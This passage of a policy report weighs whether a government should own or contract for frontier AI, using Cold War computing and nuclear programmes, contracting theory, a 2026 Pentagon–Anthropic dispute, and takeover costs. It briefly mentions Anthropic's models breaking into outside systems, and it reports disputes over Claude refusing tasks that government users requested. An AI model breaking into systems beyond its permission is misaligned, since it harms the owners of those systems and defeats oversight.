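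That could happen often, because the proposed checkpoints require a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for the next step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, asks for documentation of this kind before any further frontier reinforcement learning, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it may be impossible to make a watertight safety case for a very advanced model before training it, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A government that had started the project to beat China would find a pause very hard to accept. For years, the managers of Rocky Flats put off a far less expensive decision, whether to move leaking drums out of a field.

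## What separated the successes from the failures, and whether ownership mattered

The Navy's reactors and the Rocky Flats weapons plant had the same owner but very different safety records. The computing programs vary just as much. The table gives short answers to the six questions for the main cases, with the two nuclear programs last.

| Program | Goal | Owner | Who did the work | Who chose the direction | Did a user depend on it? | What came out |
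|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Track bombers, guide fighters | US Air Force | MIT, IBM, nonprofits | Lincoln Laboratory | Yes | A working network, late; core memory |
| CII (Plan Calcul) | A French rival to IBM | Private groups, with state money | CII | State agency and shareholders | Weakly, through protected orders | No rival to IBM; a research institute |
| Bull after 1982 | Keep a French computer maker | French state | Company staff | Managers and foreign partners | Weakly | Heavy losses, then a sale |
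| ES EVM | Copy IBM's System/360 | Soviet-bloc states | State institutes and factories | State planners | Captive customers | Over 15,000 machines, years behind |
| OGAS | Plan the Soviet economy by network | Soviet state | Glushkov's institute | Nobody with authority | No | Nothing built |
| Minitel | Online directory and services | State telephone administration | Its laboratory and private firms | The administration | Yes, once terminals arrived | Over 6 million terminals; closed in 2012 |
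| VLSI project | Finer lines on chips | Mostly the companies | Company and state engineers | The companies and a state engineer | Yes, the companies' factories | Better chip-making equipment |
| Fifth Generation | A computer that reasons | Japanese state | Researchers on loan from companies | MITI's committee, then ICOT | No | Trained researchers, unused machines |
| Strategic Computing | Machine intelligence | Mostly contractors | Universities and companies | DARPA's managers | Navy and Air Force yes, Army no | One application of three; speech recognition |
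| Weapons-laboratory supercomputers | Replace nuclear tests | Energy Department | Laboratory staff and suppliers | Laboratory scientists | Yes | Working machines and programs |
| Virtual Case File | Replace the FBI's paper files | FBI | SAIC | Nobody consistently | Yes | Nothing usable |
| Sentinel | The same | FBI | Lockheed Martin, then a mixed team | Lockheed Martin, then the FBI | Yes | A system in daily use |
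| HealthCare.gov | Sell health insurance | US health department | 33 companies, then one joint team | Nobody clearly, then the joint team | Yes | Failure at launch, repair in two months |
| Falcon | A leading open model | Abu Dhabi | State institute | The institute | No | Close to the frontier in 2023, then small models |
| Apertus | An open, lawful model | Swiss public institutions | Their own researchers | The researchers | A few | Met its aims, about two years behind |
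| Korean AI contest | 95% of the best models | The companies | The companies | The companies, with a ministry as judge | Partly | Better models, but a new plan |
| Genesis Mission | Double research productivity | Mixed | Laboratories, universities, companies | Energy Department | Few projects | Mostly awards and pledges so far |
| Navy reactors | Power for warships | Navy and AEC | Contractors and shipyards | Rickover's office | Yes, the crews | No reactor accident, by the Navy's account |
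| Hanford and Rocky Flats | Plutonium and weapon parts | AEC, then Energy Department | Contractors | Officials who set production targets | Yes, the armed forces | Weapons and severe contamination |

### Six possible causes

Histories of these programs often give the same explanations for success: a user who needed the result, an informed buyer, a known target, competing suppliers, stable leadership and freedom to change approach. No program succeeds without a necessary cause or fails with a sufficient one, but a cause that is neither may still help.

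Having users who are waiting for a system does not fully explain which programs succeeded. SAGE, the weapons laboratories' supercomputers and the Navy's fleet-planning software all had such users, and all three worked. But the Virtual Case File failed even though FBI agents needed a case-file system throughout, and Apertus met its aims with few users waiting for it. Users also notice only some kinds of failure. The armed forces would have noticed a late shipment of plutonium but had no reason to notice a leaking drum.

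The evidence for an informed buyer is better because it includes comparisons within a single program. The FBI and the health department kept the same purpose and much of the same software, and both projects recovered once people who understood software took charge. Still, Argonne knew exactly what it wanted from Aurora and got it more than six years late, because Intel could not make the chip. The Air Force got a working SAGE while relying on Lincoln Laboratory for much of its judgement, so the buyer's own staff do not have to be the experts. But for every complex system that worked, somebody on the buyer's side could judge the work and had enough authority to act on that judgement. The people who could judge HealthCare.gov before its launch had no such authority.

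A known target was not enough for success. It could explain why Japan's VLSI project did better than its Fifth Generation project, but Soviet planners also had one, since they were copying an existing machine, and they still fell years behind. It also seems to matter whether a rival can change the target. The FBI's filing needs did not change when a competitor released a product, whereas a program trying to match IBM's newest computer or the best available AI model has a target that changes with new releases. CII, the Soviet factories and Korea's contest all chased a rival, and none of them has caught it. The VLSI companies did catch their rivals, but they were already strong manufacturers, and they could plan a generation ahead because they knew how fine the next circuit lines had to be.

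Competing suppliers protect a buyer if one of them fails. When Aurora was late, the Energy Department had Frontier, while France had only CII. But the Air Force bought all its SAGE computers from IBM, and the Navy has kept to a few reactor designs. Competition can also spread scarce resources too thinly. Korea divided its GPUs among several teams, and the companies then told the ministry that reaching the frontier would require pooling resources. Competition is most expensive when every supplier needs billions of dollars' worth of compute, as frontier developers do.

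Of the possible explanations for success, stable leadership has the weakest support. Rickover ran the Navy's reactor program successfully for 33 years, while the FBI's technology effort failed as 15 people passed through its key posts in about three. But stability can also keep a bad plan in place. The Soviet Union kept the same computer policy for two decades as it fell further behind, and the FBI's Sentinel project recovered because the bureau changed who was in charge.

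Programs did better when they were free to change their approach but kept a fixed purpose. Livermore waited to choose El Capitan's processors and got a much faster machine. The FBI's team dropped functions it could do without. ICOT could not give up logic programming, because that was the reason it existed. But France's state-backed computer champion went through five sources of designs in 25 years without settling on a strategy, and DARPA changed its management scheme so often that machine intelligence eventually dropped out of its goals.

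So two explanations of success still hold once amended. Someone on the buyer's side has to be able to judge the work and act on that judgement, and the people doing the work have to be able to change the method without changing the purpose. The amendments are a reason for caution, because anyone can make an explanation fit by adjusting it after each counterexample. Hindsight is another, because it is easier to call a buyer well informed once the product works.

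### Ownership and who did the work

Ownership does not distinguish the successes from the failures. The state owned SAGE, Minitel, the weapons laboratories' machines and Sentinel, which all worked, but it also owned the Virtual Case File and Bull, which did not. Private companies owned most of the results of the VLSI project, which succeeded, but they also owned CII, which failed.

The pattern in who did the work is clearer. Companies, universities or nonprofits did much of it in nearly every program, including state-owned ones. Public employees did most of the technical work in only three of the programs that produced anything: the Soviet-bloc computers, Falcon and Apertus. The Soviet bloc fell behind, Abu Dhabi's Falcon came close to the frontier for about a year, and Switzerland's Apertus was never meant to reach it. None of these shows what a rich and determined government could do with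 its own staff. There is good evidence that a state can own advanced technology that others build for it, but very little about whether a state can build at the frontier itself.

### When economists would own instead of buy

The best-known economic theory of the choice between government ownership and private contracting comes from *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997). No contract can describe everything a buyer wants. A contract for a private prison can fix the number of cells and the size of the meals, but it cannot describe good judgement in a guard. Whoever owns the prison decides what the contract leaves out.

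In their model, the person running a service can look for ways to improve it or to cut its cost. Cutting the cost may harm quality in ways the contract does not cover.

- **A private contractor** can cut costs without asking and keep all the savings. For a better service, the contractor has to negotiate a higher price and gets about half of what the improvement is worth.
- **A state employee** needs permission for either change. The state can then carry out most of the idea without that employee, who therefore gains little.

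Contractors try harder to improve quality and to cut costs. The extra effort on quality is good, but they cut costs too much because they ignore the damage to anything the contract leaves out.

Suppose a state wants an AI system, and there are two possible improvements, each of which would take $4 million worth of effort to find. One saves $10 million by dropping a safety test that the contract does not mention. The other improves quality and is worth $20 million to the state. A contractor would gain $10 million from each, so it would pursue both. A state employee who gets 15% of the value would gain only $1.5 million and $3 million, so they would pursue neither. The contractor's two improvements are worth $22 million after the cost of the effort, before counting any harm from dropping the test.

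| Situation | Expected harm | Net gain from contracting | Net gain from ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test hardly matters | $5 million | $17 million | 0 |
| Without the test, there is a 1% chance of a $6 billion accident | $60 million | −$38 million | 0 |
| The contract requires the test | 0 | $16 million | 0 |

The zeros mean that the state gets the basic service without improvements. Contracting is better until the expected harm passes $22 million, or at any level of danger if the contract can require the test. The case for ownership therefore rests on dangers that the buyer cannot write into a contract. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny thought there was a strong case for state provision of police and armed forces, and for private provision of garbage collection and weapons production. They also noted that corruption in purchasing strengthens the case for ownership, while patronage inside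 government weakens it.

### Which description fits frontier AI

Frontier AI fits both descriptions, depending on which quality the state cares about. On capability, it resembles weapons production, and the theory favors buying. A buyer can test whether a model writes good code or translates accurately, and can switch if a rival model does it better. Models also improve so fast that weak incentives would sacrifice large gains.

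Safety is much harder to put in a contract. No contract could have required a test for the circumstances in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, because nobody had thought of such a test. Government lawyers similarly argued in court in July 2026 that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

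That argument favors ownership less than it seems to. The theory assumes that the state wants the hidden quality and that only the contractor is tempted to cut it. At Hanford and Rocky Flats, the state's own production targets did much of the damage. Ownership also does not make a model less opaque, and an owner can only require staff to run tests that already exist.

The theory also compares only two options, and it treats the state as the main customer. Frontier developers sell to hundreds of millions of people, so the public would bear much of the harm from a bad model even if the government never bought it. A law requiring the same tests of every developer would address that danger better than careful purchasing would. The case for ownership is probably strongest for the few activities where a hidden shortcut could do enormous harm, such as training the most dangerous models and guarding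 their weights, and it holds only if the state puts safety ahead of speed.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested how much control a government can get by buying AI rather than owning it. The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude in classified systems and wanted it to be available for "all lawful purposes", according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

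On February 27 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude. The formal letters followed on March 3. The government had never applied this label to an American company before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, but required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement.

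The Pentagon had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, and the results conflict. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing the government, and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

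On September 25 a D.C. Circuit appeals panel upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority reasoned that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work when needed. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation that was under way overseas. The majority rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted over a refused contract term and not over Anthropic's opinions.

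Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. But they differ on the government's motive, and the judges in Washington also disagreed among themselves about what a supply-chain risk is. The 2018 law they applied covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority read "manipulate" to include any skilled control, so the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant hostile acts that rely on deception. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon found unreasonable.

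CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes both opinions and sides with Henderson. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, supported Anthropic in the case, but its worry about ordinary license terms is reasonable, since nearly every software company sets limits on use. The majority also had a point, since a commander cannot safely rely on a system that may refuse an order in the middle of an operation, whatever the supplier's motive.

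The two sides disagree about the remedy. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that does not trust a model can stop buying it, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures first. The government's lawyer answered that the Pentagon had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If the Pentagon had only ended its own contracts with Anthropic, Claude would have remained in systems that other contractors sold to it. But the Pentagon could have asked those contractors to use a different model without calling Anthropic a security risk, and Judge Lin's ruling left it free to do so. The Pentagon may reject Claude as unsuitable, but it may not use the dispute to cut Anthropic off from unrelated business, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), from the newsletter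 Popular AI.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

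### What a state can get by contract

The Pentagon did fairly well as a customer. By September, about six months after the designation, it had moved roughly 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Emil Michael, who was in charge of the move, admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of who was right in the dispute, because a different company could take the lead in any month. He also said military users preferred the newer ChatGPT models to Claude, though he had an obvious reason to say so.

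Besides the model, the government's platform seems to have limited users. One official told Vincent that Claude could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the platform, which did not let staff build agents or connect the AI to their email. Owning Anthropic would not have removed those restrictions.

Competition between developers makes many things available by contract:

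- capable models at a negotiated price, and a replacement if one falls behind
- versions that run on closed networks, or open weights that the state can adapt itself
- early access for testing, and help from the developer's staff
- promises about how long a model will stay available

A contract is much less useful when the state wants something the developer refuses to sell. Even if the developer agreed to "all lawful purposes," the model would still refuse what it was trained to refuse, so the developer would have to retrain it or supply a different version. Buying a model also does not let the state choose the developer's next research project or stop other customers from buying the same model.

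The government has tried to fill one of these gaps by order. In June a presidential memo required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). This protects soldiers from suddenly losing a model. But a supplier that discovered a dangerous flaw might also have to wait for permission to fix it.

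A government that owned the company could order the retraining, and the company would have no right to refuse, but its staff could still leave. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, which suggests that some of the people a state project would need have similar objections. MIT got its way over SAGE in 1953 partly by threatening to withdraw.

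Whether a refusal is a defect or a safeguard depends on how much we trust the government making the request. One of the two uses that Anthropic refused, mass surveillance of Americans, is also what David Sacks fears from a central government AI. Private ownership let Anthropic refuse publicly and argue its case in court. But this safeguard is weak if another developer will take the contract the same day.

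### How often the US government has controlled new technologies

One researcher has estimated how often the US government controlled the development of an important technology, as a starting point for predicting who will control the first AGI. The estimate uses Bill Anderson-Samways's list of 27.5 innovations from 1886 to 2023. "Control" means the ability to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. By that definition, the government controlled 7.7 of the innovations, or 28%. The counts include fractions because some innovations had more than one developer.

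| Group | Innovations | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Cost above $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

Frontier AI is expensive, so the researcher gave the costly innovations three times as much weight and got 31%. The result was 30% in an illustrative scenario with a US-China cold war and 20% in a peaceful one.

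These differences are too small to be reliable with so few cases. Chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the 16 percentage points between wartime and peacetime. If one of the eight expensive innovations moved into or out of government control, the 38% would become 50% or 25%. Even if the list were a random sample, the true overall share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 47%.

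A more basic objection is that the list codes government control unreliably. A critic pointed out that it classes the airplane as having no government control because the Wright brothers were private inventors, although aircraft makers worked for the US government during the Second World War. It classes the decoding of the human genome the same way, although the government started, largely funded and directed the Human Genome Project. By the same logic, AI would already count as private, since the inventors of neural networks had little to do with the government. The critic also found the entries uneven in scope, ranging from "nanotechnology" to altering the host range of a virus.

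The researcher replied that the labels are approximate but should be reasonable on average. Errors average out only if they go in both directions, and both of the critic's main examples understate the government's role. Counting them as fully controlled would raise the share from 28% to 35%, though full control would be too generous for the genome, which a company, Celera, decoded in parallel. The government seems to have controlled a substantial minority of major technologies, but the exact percentage should not carry much weight in a forecast.

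The distinction between government staff and contractors is no firmer. The researcher estimated that contractors completed only 22% of the innovations under government control, but he or she counted the people of the Manhattan Project as government workers and the builders of ENIAC, an early computer at the University of Pennsylvania, as academics. A contractor, the University of California, ran Los Alamos during the war, and classifying the Manhattan Project differently would change the result a great deal.

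### Famous programs are not a random sample

The 28% also does not measure how well governments develop technology, because the list contains only technologies that somebody eventually developed. Failed programs such as OGAS cannot appear on it, so they do not lower the figure, however many there are.

The cases in the table have a different bias, because historians chose most of them for being dramatic. Suppose a government runs 100 programs, of which 10 are triumphs, 10 are fiascos and 80 do moderately well. If historians write about all the triumphs and fiascos but only five of the others, 40% of the programs they cover will be triumphs and 40% will be fiascos. A reader would conclude that government programs usually end in triumph or fiasco, when most of them did moderately well.

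Public failures are also better documented than private ones. The Government Accountability Office and the inspectors general publish long reports on projects that go wrong, while a company can cancel a project and say little. Comparing the known failures of each therefore makes governments look worse. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because intelligence agencies can hide failures that a civilian department would have to explain to Congress. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

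This affects some of the six explanations more than others. A pattern across the whole table could easily come from which programs became famous. The comparison of Sentinel before and after October 2010 is safer, but the FBI's recovery probably drew attention because it was unusual, and historians may have written less about agencies that took over a failing project and made it worse.

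## Whether the US government could run a frontier AI developer today

In the 1950s and 1960s the federal government was the largest funder and buyer of advanced computing in the United States, but private developers now far outspend it. Federal spending on research of all kinds peaked at nearly 2% of gross domestic product in 1964. It fell to about 0.7% over the next fifty years, according to Gruber and Johnson's figures in Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline*. A government that wanted its own frontier developer would have to buy into an industry that doesn't need its money.

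### The price of a takeover

Anthropic ended its first trading day in November 2026 at $97.17 a share, making it worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The federal government spent $7.40 trillion in fiscal 2026 and ran a deficit of $1.99 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Buying Anthropic at that price would cost almost a quarter of a year's federal spending.

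OpenAI has no market price, but Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, puts its latest private valuation target at $1.25 trillion. Buying both companies would cost about $3 trillion, one and a half times the year's deficit.

The government would have to borrow the money. It now pays $1.36 trillion a year in interest on a debt of just over $40 trillion, or about 3.4%. At that rate, interest on the purchase of Anthropic alone would be about $60 billion a year. The government would receive the company's profits, but Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, and most of that goes to computing and staff. The purchase would pay for itself only if the company continued to grow very quickly under government ownership.

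Nobody could fix the price in advance, either, because it would depend heavily on when a court valued the company. Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to more than $110 in the week to December 1, which added about half a trillion dollars to the value of its roughly 18 billion shares.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation", normally the market price. This rules out the journalist Ackerman's proposal in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) to seize the AI companies without buying out their owners.

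The government might not need to buy a whole AI company to control it. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) suggests that it could take just two special shares in Anthropic. One lets a trust appoint most of the company's directors. The other carries 50.1% of the votes and belongs to a company that the founders control. Neither gives its holder any claim on the profits. A court would probably price the shares above zero, since control is worth something, but perhaps far below the value of the whole firm.

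By contrast, buying even 51% of the ordinary shares, for about $890 billion, would not give the government control, because the founders could still outvote it. The same problem would weaken Sanders's proposed public fund at Anthropic unless the law overrode the company's voting rules.

Porcaro accepts that judges might be skeptical of the idea, that other shareholders would sue and that engineers could leave. Departures matter most for the price, because an AI company's market value depends heavily on its staff's future work. If the engineers left, rivals would soon overtake the models the state owned.

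### What a crash program would buy

A government could build its own developer instead of buying a company, as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program built their own organisations. The Congressional Research Service (2009) put the total cost, in 2008 dollars, at about $22 billion for the Manhattan Project and $98 billion for Apollo. Each took about 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year. The table converts such shares into dollars, using a GDP of about $30.5 trillion.

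| Yearly spending | Share of GDP | Amount at today's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | About $122 billion |
| All of NASA at the height of Apollo | 0.8% | About $244 billion |
| All federal research, 1964 | Nearly 2% | About $600 billion |
| Capital spending of five technology companies, 2026 | 2.7% | Up to $828 billion |

The last row comes from *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, up to $88 billion. Some of this spending is not for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but the total is still nearly seven times what a new Manhattan Project would spend and is approaching the US defense budget of about $1 trillion.

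Congress could still afford to fund one frontier developer, though, without matching the whole industry. The $122 billion is more than twice the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. It would take about 1.6% of federal spending, less than the 2.2% that Apollo took at its peak.

The rising cost of staying at the frontier is a harder problem. OpenAI's computing budget roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, and if it tripled again it would reach $150 billion in 2027. The Manhattan Project also cost five times its planners' first estimate, but it could stop once it had a bomb. A government AI developer would have to ask Congress for more money every year to stay at the frontier.

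### Chips and electricity

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI how much compute a national project could gather by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool the country's private AI chips and invest about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did.

1. The AI chips already in the United States in mid-2025 were worth about $99 billion after depreciation.
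2. If Nvidia's sales continued to grow as before, American buyers would add an average of about $230 billion worth a year.
3. Together, these chips would have the power of about 27 million of Nvidia's H100s.
4. If all of them worked on one model for 100 days, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations.

As a check, Berg and Ho estimated how much computation a budget of $244 billion a year for three years would buy, and got 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 500 times the largest training run at the time. The budget in the check is modeled on NASA's whole budget. At the Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP, the same method gives half as much computation.

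Private companies' computing capacity has since grown so fast that 27 million no longer looks enormous. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute. If the total tripled again and their share held, the five would own more than 40 million by the end of 2026.

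The developers themselves use much less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Compute in use | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
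| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

The five together had about 6 million, less than a quarter of Berg and Ho's figure. A national project's advantage would thus come mostly from pooling compute. Berg and Ho thought that pooling, without extra money, would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year.

Pooling chips would also take them away from services people use. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running its products, which have around one billion users. A government would have to switch off those services for months to put every chip into one training run, or settle for a much smaller run. Berg and Ho also warn that larger runs need preliminary experiments, which take time however many chips a project has. A war over Taiwan, which might be the reason for starting the project, could cut off the supply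 of new chips.

According to one analysis, electricity would be less of an obstacle. By its calculation, 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027, and the government could put the project's orders first.

Berg and Ho's figure of 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. It allows about 270 watts per H100 equivalent, while OpenAI's data centers had about 1,100 at the end of 2025. Part of the difference is that Berg and Ho expected newer chips to use less power for the same work. But they also assumed that chips running at 40% of their top speed would draw only 40% of their full power, when in practice AI chips can draw most of their full power at that speed. Without this assumption, the figure would be about 18 gigawatts. That would still not be out of reach, because OpenAI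 alone expects its data centers to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027.

Taking over a developer would not solve the problem of finding chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly all of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Anthropic also rents a data center from SpaceX, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. If the contracts survived a change of owner, the government would take over the leases and rent from some of the largest remaining private AI companies.

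### What the law allows

The Defense Production Act is the government's easiest legal tool to use. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, and has renewed it many times. It lets the president make companies fill defense orders before other orders, decide how suppliers share out scarce materials, and lend money to expand production. If a power company and a government AI project ordered turbines from the same factory, for example, the government could make the factory supply the project first. Berg and Ho note that the government used the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic.

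The Defense Production Act is well suited to getting chips and turbines, but it does not transfer ownership of a company to the government. Berg and Ho expected it to let the government requisition power plants as well, but the act doesn't clearly allow this, because Congress let its explicit requisition power lapse in 1953. No court has decided whether the government could use the act's remaining powers to make a developer retrain a model.

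A president who tried to seize a company without Congress's approval would face a Supreme Court precedent from 1952. In April of that year, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of steel for the Korean War. The mills' managers kept running them on the government's behalf. In June the Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither.

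Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case. Jackson reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when Congress opposes it. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants to end strikes and had decided against it. Congress has neither approved nor rejected a takeover of AI companies, so a president's power to order one would be uncertain. The Court did not allow the steel seizure even during the Korean War, so an AI emergency would have to be very serious to persuade it to allow a takeover.

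The steel case does not protect companies from powers that Congress has already granted. The export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June and the law under which the Pentagon called the company a supply-chain risk both came from Congress. This helps explain why soft nationalization has advanced much faster than government ownership.

The government can also bargain for shares, as it did with Intel in August 2025. It paid for its $8.9 billion stake entirely with federal grants it had already promised. The deal needed no new law because the government had money that Intel wanted. The leading AI developers can raise far more from investors, so officials would have to offer something else, such as contracts, permits or gentler treatment. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* objects to the government being a company's customer, regulator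 and shareholder at once, since it could then influence decisions without giving a formal order. That is a reasonable worry even for people who want more control of AI, because it would be hard to hold officials to account for informal influence.

A takeover would probably be legal if Congress clearly authorized it and the government paid the companies fairly. But the companies would have time to argue over the price, and their staff could use that time to find other jobs.

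### Keeping the researchers

The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. Leading AI researchers earn many times that, much of it in shares. In 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Very few researchers are offered that much, but an experienced engineer at a leading developer would also take a large pay cut to join the civil service.

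Contractor-operated laboratories are the usual way around civil service pay limits, because their staff are not civil servants. Federal law still caps how much the government will reimburse for any one contractor employee's pay, but the cap is more than $600,000 a year. Agencies may make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers with scarce skills, and the contractor can pay more out of its own money.

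That would be enough for many good engineers, but a government laboratory has no shares to give them, and shares have made many AI researchers rich. The weapons laboratories recruit people who accept lower pay to do work they cannot do elsewhere. A government AI project could offer such work if it had far more compute than any company, or if the state had closed the other places to do it.

Security clearances would exclude more people than government pay would. Only US citizens can normally get one, and the checks for the highest levels can take many months. The think tank MacroPolo studied leading researchers who published at a major AI conference in 2022. Among those working at US institutions, 38% had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied abroad have since become citizens, so the share who could not get a clearance is smaller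 than these figures suggest, but it would probably still be large.

The Manhattan Project handled a similar problem by making exceptions for foreign scientists. Enrico Fermi, who led the work on the first nuclear reactor, was legally an enemy alien for much of 1942 because he was an Italian citizen. The project also cleared Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team, who passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. A government AI project would have to either lose much of its talent or accept some risk of espionage.

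A contractor-operated laboratory could reduce the loss of foreign researchers by separating open research from classified work. The Energy Department's civilian laboratories employ many foreign scientists on open research, while its weapons laboratories keep classified work in secured areas. This separation would be harder with a frontier model, because the people who train it need access to what the government wants to protect.

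Researchers might also resign, and the state cannot force them to stay. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within days. Those employees had a job offer from Microsoft and a financial interest in Altman's return, so the case does not prove that they would leave over principle. But it suggests that a developer is worth little to an owner its staff reject.

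The number of researchers who would leave depends on where else they could work. If the government took over one company, its researchers could quickly join a rival. If it took over all of them, researchers would have to change fields or move abroad, so fewer would leave. But taking over every company would also end the competition between suppliers that has protected government buyers when one supplier failed.

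An existing developer could run the laboratory under contract, as the University of California ran Los Alamos. Its staff could keep their employer and perhaps their shares, and the government would own the work. Officials would then depend on the developer's judgement, as the Air Force depended on Lincoln Laboratory's. The operator would also be hard to replace. Los Alamos kept most of its scientists when its contractor changed because the weapons work existed nowhere else, but AI researchers would have other places to do similar work.

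### Where the nuclear analogy holds

The Manhattan Project is the most common model for a government AI program, but its reputation as a triumph of government science is misleading. *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) points out that Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, accounted for only 4% of the spending. About 80% went to the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made uranium and plutonium. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, and industrial contractors did much of the work.

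This part of the comparison fits AI well, because frontier developers also spend most of their money on industrial equipment, and a national project would need private firms to build and run that equipment. Power is also concentrated in both cases. A US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and Gibbons observes that the heads of a few AI companies can each decide to release a model that might harm millions of people. A government takeover would move that decision to officials, and perhaps to the president. It would reduce the danger only if other people could block a release, as some members of Congress want for the first use of nuclear weapons.

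The analogy with the Manhattan Project is much weaker on what the project would produce. A bomb has one use, and the July 1945 test in New Mexico proved that the design worked. AI is a product in general use, and no single test would mark the end of the work. Frontier developers already have more than a billion users, whereas nobody was selling atomic bombs in 1942. Gibbons cites two other scholars who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a model that anyone can use and improve. A thief could also copy stolen model weights almost for free, but would still need uranium to build a bomb from a stolen design.

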